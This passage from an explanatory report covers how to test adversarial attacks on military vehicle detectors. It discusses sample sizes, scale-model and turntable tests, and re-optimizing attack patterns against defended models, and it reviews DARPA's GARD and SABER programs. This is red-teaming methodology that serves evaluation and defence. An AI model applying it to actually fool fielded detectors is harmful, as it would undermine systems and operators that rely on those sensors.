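Doubling the frame rate would barely help, because 4,000 frames from the same 20 passes still give an effective sample of about 40. Spreading the original 2,000 frames over 40 passes would raise the effective sample to 78 and lower the bound to 3.7%.

If a test has no successes, testers can't estimate the correlation between frames, ρ, from its results, because every frame has the same outcome. They can estimate ρ from the control passes if the detector misses some of those frames, but ρ may differ in the attack passes. The cautious choice is to count each pass as one trial, which gives the 13.9% bound.

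Passes can also resemble each other. Twenty passes over one truck on one afternoon share the print, the weather and the way someone attached the sheet, so the bound applies only to that truck on that afternoon. All 22 videos in the desert trial, for instance, followed one jeep.

### What a null result can rule out

Before filming, testers should calculate their test's power, which is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. If an attack succeeded 2% of the time, a test with an effective sample of 40 would have a 45% chance of recording no successes. At a true rate of 5%, that chance would be 13%.

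Comparing the pattern with the plain sheet takes more passes, because the detector will sometimes miss the truck under either. If *p*₁ is the miss rate with the plain sheet and *p*₂ the rate with the pattern, the number of independent passes needed for each covering is roughly

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false positive in a one-sided test.

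| Missed with plain sheet | Missed with pattern | Passes needed for each covering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | about 9 |
| 10% | 25% | about 77 |
| 10% | 15% | about 540 |

The 90 passes for each covering in the invented matrix would therefore be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, if the passes were independent, but not a rise of five. A very large effect would show up within a day of flying. Testers should plan the test around the smallest increase that would change how they use the sensor, since proving a smaller effect could take hundreds of flights with no practical benefit.

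The number of vehicles can matter more than the number of passes. Shrestha's group estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing three vehicles at random, with replacement, from its three test vehicles. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the attack works on each vehicle separately. The group concludes that an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the attack has no effect. The invented test has only two trucks, so the money would probably be better spent on more trucks than on more passes over the same two.

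### From replayed images to flight

Testers can start with cheap methods and move to expensive ones as the claim survives.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out | Radar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed images | Whether the model has the weakness | Printing, placement and the sensor's response | Simulated echoes added to recorded raw signals |
| Scale models | Effects of shape, colour and size in the image | Full-size surfaces, haze and vehicle heat | Metal-coated models measured at a shorter wavelength |
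| Tower or turntable | A real target and sensor under repeatable conditions | Aircraft motion and most long-range effects | Radar on a tower or rail, or a vehicle turning in front of a fixed radar |
| Flight | The whole system, including tracking and operators | Sites, seasons and vehicles not in the test | An airborne radar over vehicles with and without reflectors |

Replay is also the cheapest way to check a model update, because testers can run old footage of a real printed pattern through the new version. For radar, they should keep the raw signals as well as the finished images. They can add a reflector's simulated echo to the raw signals before the software forms the image, which avoids the error of adding brightness to the finished image.

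Yu and Chopra's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, illustrates the second stage. They examined how changes to a military vehicle's appearance degrade a neural network's performance. They altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, then photographed them with a smartphone. They also assembled training and test images of the two vehicles and trained networks that combined the standard ResNet and Inception designs.

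A Bradley is about 6.5 m long, so its model is about 19 cm long. In a camera image, the model looks as large from 2 m as the real vehicle would from 70 m. Researchers can therefore try many changes in a day without borrowing an armoured vehicle. But a phone camera differs from a military sensor, and a network may recognize a toy less reliably than the real vehicle. A test of the unaltered model is therefore an essential control. A small model can also exaggerate an attack's effect, as it did in the Peugeot tests.

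A scale model cools faster than the full-size object because it stores heat in proportion to its volume and loses it in proportion to its surface. A solid 1/35-scale model would cool roughly 35 times faster, so thermal tests need real vehicles early on. A camera on a tower can record a vehicle through a full day and night, including the hours when it and its background are equally warm.

In a scale-model radar test, the wavelength has to shrink in proportion to the model. At 1/35 scale, a 3 cm wavelength becomes about 0.86 mm, and the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, shrinks by a factor of 35², or 1,225. Coatings may behave differently at the shorter wavelength, so scale models are better for testing reflector shapes and positions than absorbing materials.

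A turntable replaces the radar's flight path with the vehicle's rotation. If the vehicle turns through a small angle Δθ, in radians, the resolution across the line of sight is

δ = λ ÷ (2Δθ).

On a turntable, a vehicle must turn about 3 degrees for a radar with a 3 cm wavelength to resolve 0.3 m, so a full rotation provides about 120 separate images. The reflectors stay in the same place on the vehicle throughout, so these images provide little information about the effect of placement errors. The waves reaching the vehicle are close to flat only if the radar is more than about 2*D*² ÷ λ away, where *D* is the vehicle's length and λ is the wavelength. For a 7 m vehicle, that distance is more than 3 km, so a shorter test range needs special equipment or processing to correct for curved waves. Even so, a turntable test could provide a measured image of a vehicle and its added reflectors together,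 which the simulated reflector studies lack.

For test flights, the team should add a reflector of known brightness well away from the target to calibrate the radar. They should also record the positions of the aircraft, vehicle and reflectors, since small shifts can change how the echoes combine.

Failure at an early stage is a good reason to stop only if that stage favours the attacker. Replay usually favours the attacker because it removes most physical obstacles. But some infrared patches did better in physical tests than in digital ones.

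### Retesting a defended model

When developers retrain a model or add a filter, a pattern made for the old version is no longer a white-box attack. If the pattern's success rate drops from 80% to 20%, the model may have become more robust, or the pattern may no longer fit the new version. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a defender is generally at a disadvantage because an attacker can adopt new methods after seeing the defence.

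The testers should freeze the defended model and give the attacking team its code, weights and filters. The team then designs a new attack that accounts for the defence. In the infrared tests, a patch re-optimized against the defence regained some of its effectiveness.

The report should state how much time and computing power the attack team had, because surviving an hour of attack is weaker evidence than surviving a month. If the new attack succeeds less often than the old one, the team probably optimized it badly, since it could have reused the old pattern. The testers should then report the higher of the two success rates and keep looking for a better attack.

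They also have to repeat the bare-vehicle passes and fly over ordinary traffic, to check that the defence hasn't increased false alarms.

### How a trial can mislead

Many errors leave signs in the data, provided the testers keep the controls, the scores and the record of each pass.

| What went wrong | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The detector was already failing | It misses many bare vehicles in the same cell |
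| The covering did the work | The plain sheet causes nearly as many misses as the pattern |
| Light or weather changed between conditions | Bare-vehicle results differ between the start and end of the day |
| The pattern was the wrong size in the image | It works close up but fails in the air, and its pixel width doesn't match the design |
| The testers recorded the distance or angle wrongly | Known lengths in the image disagree with the recorded position |
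| The detector had trained on the test site or vehicle | Bare-vehicle results are much worse at a new site or with a new vehicle |
| Someone chose the threshold afterwards | Many scores lie just below it, and a small change reverses the result |
| One favourable condition dominates | Most successes come from one cell, one pass or one vehicle |
| The testers dropped inconvenient runs | The results contain fewer passes than the flight log |
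| The tested model was not the one in service | The two versions give different detections on the same recorded frames |

Shrestha's group found a problem with the distance measurements for its scale-model photographs. It had reassembled a printed marker frame incorrectly, and the frame's width-to-height ratio measured 0.55 at every distance instead of 1.00. The group therefore calculated the distances from the known length of the model vehicles. A second, independent measurement of distance takes little effort and helps guard any field test against such errors.

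### What official test programs do

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two relevant programs. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop broader defences because existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). It produced Armory, a software testbed that, according to DARPA (2021), can run defences repeatedly against known attacks in different scenarios. Executive Gov (2021) reported that researchers in the program also used the APRICOT photographs of printed patches. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

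GARD's tools are most useful at the replay stage. The second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests attacks in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown. DARPA is justifying its own program here, but the scarcity of convincing outdoor trials supports its claim.

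Bastian's 2025 presentation to prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and one against an autonomous drone. Each has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, the first to establish a baseline. An attacking team tries to slow the ground vehicle or make the drone fail its mission, and may combine physical objects, altered data, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Measuring these effects is more useful to an operator than measuring a miss rate per frame.

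DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least seven days. The team will work with four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box", which the document doesn't define. Improving the defences is outside the program's scope, although the attackers will share feedback with the vehicles' developers. SABER may therefore not retest defended models, which an operator would need before trusting a fix.

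Readers should treat SABER's main score with care. Bastian defines the attacking team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights add up to 1. The goal for the last experiment is a score 40% above the baseline. With equal weights, a team could reach it by cutting both *T* and *C* from 0.6 to 0.3 while *P* stayed at 0.9, so the attack would be no more damaging than before. For the drone, Bastian also lists the mission failure rate as the numerator of *P*. Taken literally, that would lower the score when the attack worked better, so he presumably means the success rate under attack. Any published result should give *P* separately.

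SABER's two vehicles differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. Bastian suggests that this variety should make the methods applicable to new systems. But with only two vehicles, nobody could tell which difference made an attack work on one and fail on the other.

Current US test rules address some of the same issues. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the department's manuals set requirements for testers and its guidebooks explain how to meet them. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires tests of whether an AI-enabled system can survive an attack to include evasion, meaning attempts to deceive the model. Testers must also withhold an independent dataset from the developers, and program managers must define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. The manual sets no minimum number of passes and no acceptable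 success rate, so two programs could comply with tests of very different strength.

The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers testing during development, emphasizes how people work with the system and how much they trust it. This matters for attack claims because an alert operator may catch what the detector misses, while one who trusts the detector too much may not look.

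No results from SABER's exercises appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the most relevant success rates may remain secret.
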